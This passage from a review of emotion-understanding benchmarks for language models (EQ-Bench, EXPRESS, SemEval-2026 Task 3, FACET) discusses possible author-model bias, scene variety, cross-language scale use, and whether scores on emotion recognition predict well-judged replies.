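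GPT-4 wrote the dialogues in EQ-Bench, so it may be better at interpreting the emotions in them because they are expressed in its own style. A version of GPT-4 did get the highest score. Paech chose the reference answers himself to avoid favouring OpenAI's models. Among the models in his tables, GPT-4 also ranked first on MMLU and Chatbot Arena, so its first place on EQ-Bench isn't a sign of bias.

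The bigger risk may be the narrow range of scenes. Paech asked GPT-4 to write scenes with conflict or tension because the dialogues it wrote otherwise lacked emotional nuance and resolved predictably. The benchmark therefore contains few scenes of ordinary contentment or boredom.

Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the five human tests. The new scenarios were slightly less varied, with people sorting them into 6.4 groups on average, compared with 6.9 for the originals. Only 12 percent of the new scenarios closely resembled an original one. On average, the new tests were as difficult as the originals, but the difficulty of individual tests changed a lot. The new STEM was much easier, with 93 percent correct compared with 69, and the new GEMOK-Blends was much harder, with 47 percent compared with 68. On the new STEU, people's answers to different items were barely related,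 with an internal consistency of 0.11 compared with 0.41 for the original. Test developers therefore need to try model-written items on people before using them.

### What a text leaves out

No reader can identify a feeling that the text gives no evidence of. If a tenant writes only "My landlord came round today," no model can tell whether the visit was frightening or welcome. A low score on predicting what writers felt may therefore reflect missing information rather than poor understanding.

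Longer texts help only up to a point. EXPRESS posts average 259 words, compared with 13 for GoEmotions comments, yet the models still missed the writer's own emotion word most of the time. Shu and colleagues defend using these words as reference answers because people chose them freely while describing real experiences. That is a good reason to use them to measure felt emotion, but it doesn't show how much of the feeling a reader could infer from the rest of the post.

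Human readers could provide a fairer standard. GPT-4o's 31 percent would look respectable if strangers restored the writer's exact word 35 percent of the time, but if they did so 70 percent of the time, the model would clearly be missing something. Close friends of the writer would probably do better than strangers, and the difference would show how much accuracy depends on knowing the writer.

### Whether scores mean the same across languages

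In SemEval-2026 Task 3, Yu and colleagues used the same 1-to-9 scale for valence and arousal in every language. But a 7 for arousal may not mean the same thing to Japanese annotators as it does to English ones. If one group avoids the ends of the scale, a model that uses the scale consistently will have larger errors in that language. Asking bilingual people to rate the same texts in both languages would help detect these differences in how annotators use the scale.

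The Tatar and Ukrainian restaurant reviews in Task 3 are machine translations from Russian, and native speakers corrected 45.5 percent of the Tatar items and 35.6 percent of the Ukrainian ones. Differences between the Russian, Tatar and Ukrainian scores therefore can't come from different restaurants or complaints. But the reviews reflect how Russian customers express themselves, so a good score in Tatar doesn't show that a model understands how Tatar speakers express emotion.

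FACET has the same 480 items in Chinese and English. All nine models scored lower on hidden emotions in English, with GPT-5 falling from 57.6 percent in Chinese to 31.9 percent in English. Lv and colleagues relate such differences to culture, giving Chinese as an example of indirect communication and English as an example of direct communication. But it would be surprising if models developed mainly in English, such as GPT-5, understood hidden emotions so much better in Chinese.

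The items themselves may be responsible. Lv and colleagues chose the 62 emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese. Mary's question about whether her husband wants her to "avoid it" sounds odd in English, where a jealous wife would more likely say, "Should I leave you two alone?" The researchers checked the translations by translating them back, but this may not reveal that a sentence has lost its sarcasm if its literal meaning is intact.

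The human tests have a similar limitation, because researchers developed them in Australia and Switzerland. The best way to handle an unfair boss may differ elsewhere. Schlegel and colleagues warn that a response that is correct in a Western setting may not be appropriate or effective in others.

### Whether recognising a feeling predicts a good reply

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes recognising a feeling and responding well to it as separable abilities in people. A person can notice that a friend is upset and still say the wrong thing. For anyone choosing a chatbot, responding well matters at least as much as recognising the feeling.

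EQ-Bench's correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena could reflect general ability rather than a specific link between emotion scores and what users prefer. Arena's users vote on answers about all kinds of subjects, and the 11 models again ranged from very weak to very strong.

FACET tests models both on questions with fixed answers and on their replies to messages from people in distress. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the replies in pairs, which gives each tested model an Elo rating. Across the nine models tested, the correlation between average score on the fixed-answer questions and overall Elo rating for replies is about −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English.

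GPT-5 shows the contrast most clearly. It scored 53.8 percent on the English fixed-answer questions, compared with 46.9 percent for Kimi K2. Yet when Gemini compared their English replies, GPT-5 won only 1.4 percent of the comparisons that didn't end in a draw. In a Chinese-language example, a wife described her husband forgetting their anniversary. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then gave structured advice with several possible solutions. Doubao, a model from a Chinese company, pointed out that her husband had remembered a colleague's special day but not hers.

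Lv and colleagues conclude that recognition tests are a poor guide to how well a model will respond. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because with nine models the true correlation could be as high as 0.5 or 0.6. Removing GPT-5 changes the Chinese correlation from −0.25 to about 0.07. The models are also similar in general ability, which tends to lower correlations. Including some very weak models would probably have made the correlation positive, since they would have done badly on both parts.

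The result also depends on what counts as a good reply. Lv and colleagues selected Gemini as the judge after comparing several models with professional counsellors, but their criteria penalise lists, formal language and long answers. Some people in distress want practical steps. GPT-5 had the second-highest rating in English for coping advice.

Recognizing the emotion could still be necessary for a good reply, even if it isn't enough. A better test would compare replies from the same model. Researchers would check whether the model identified the emotion in each message, then have people rate its replies without seeing which emotions it named. If its replies are no better when it identifies the emotion correctly, improving its recognition score is unlikely to help the people who write to it.
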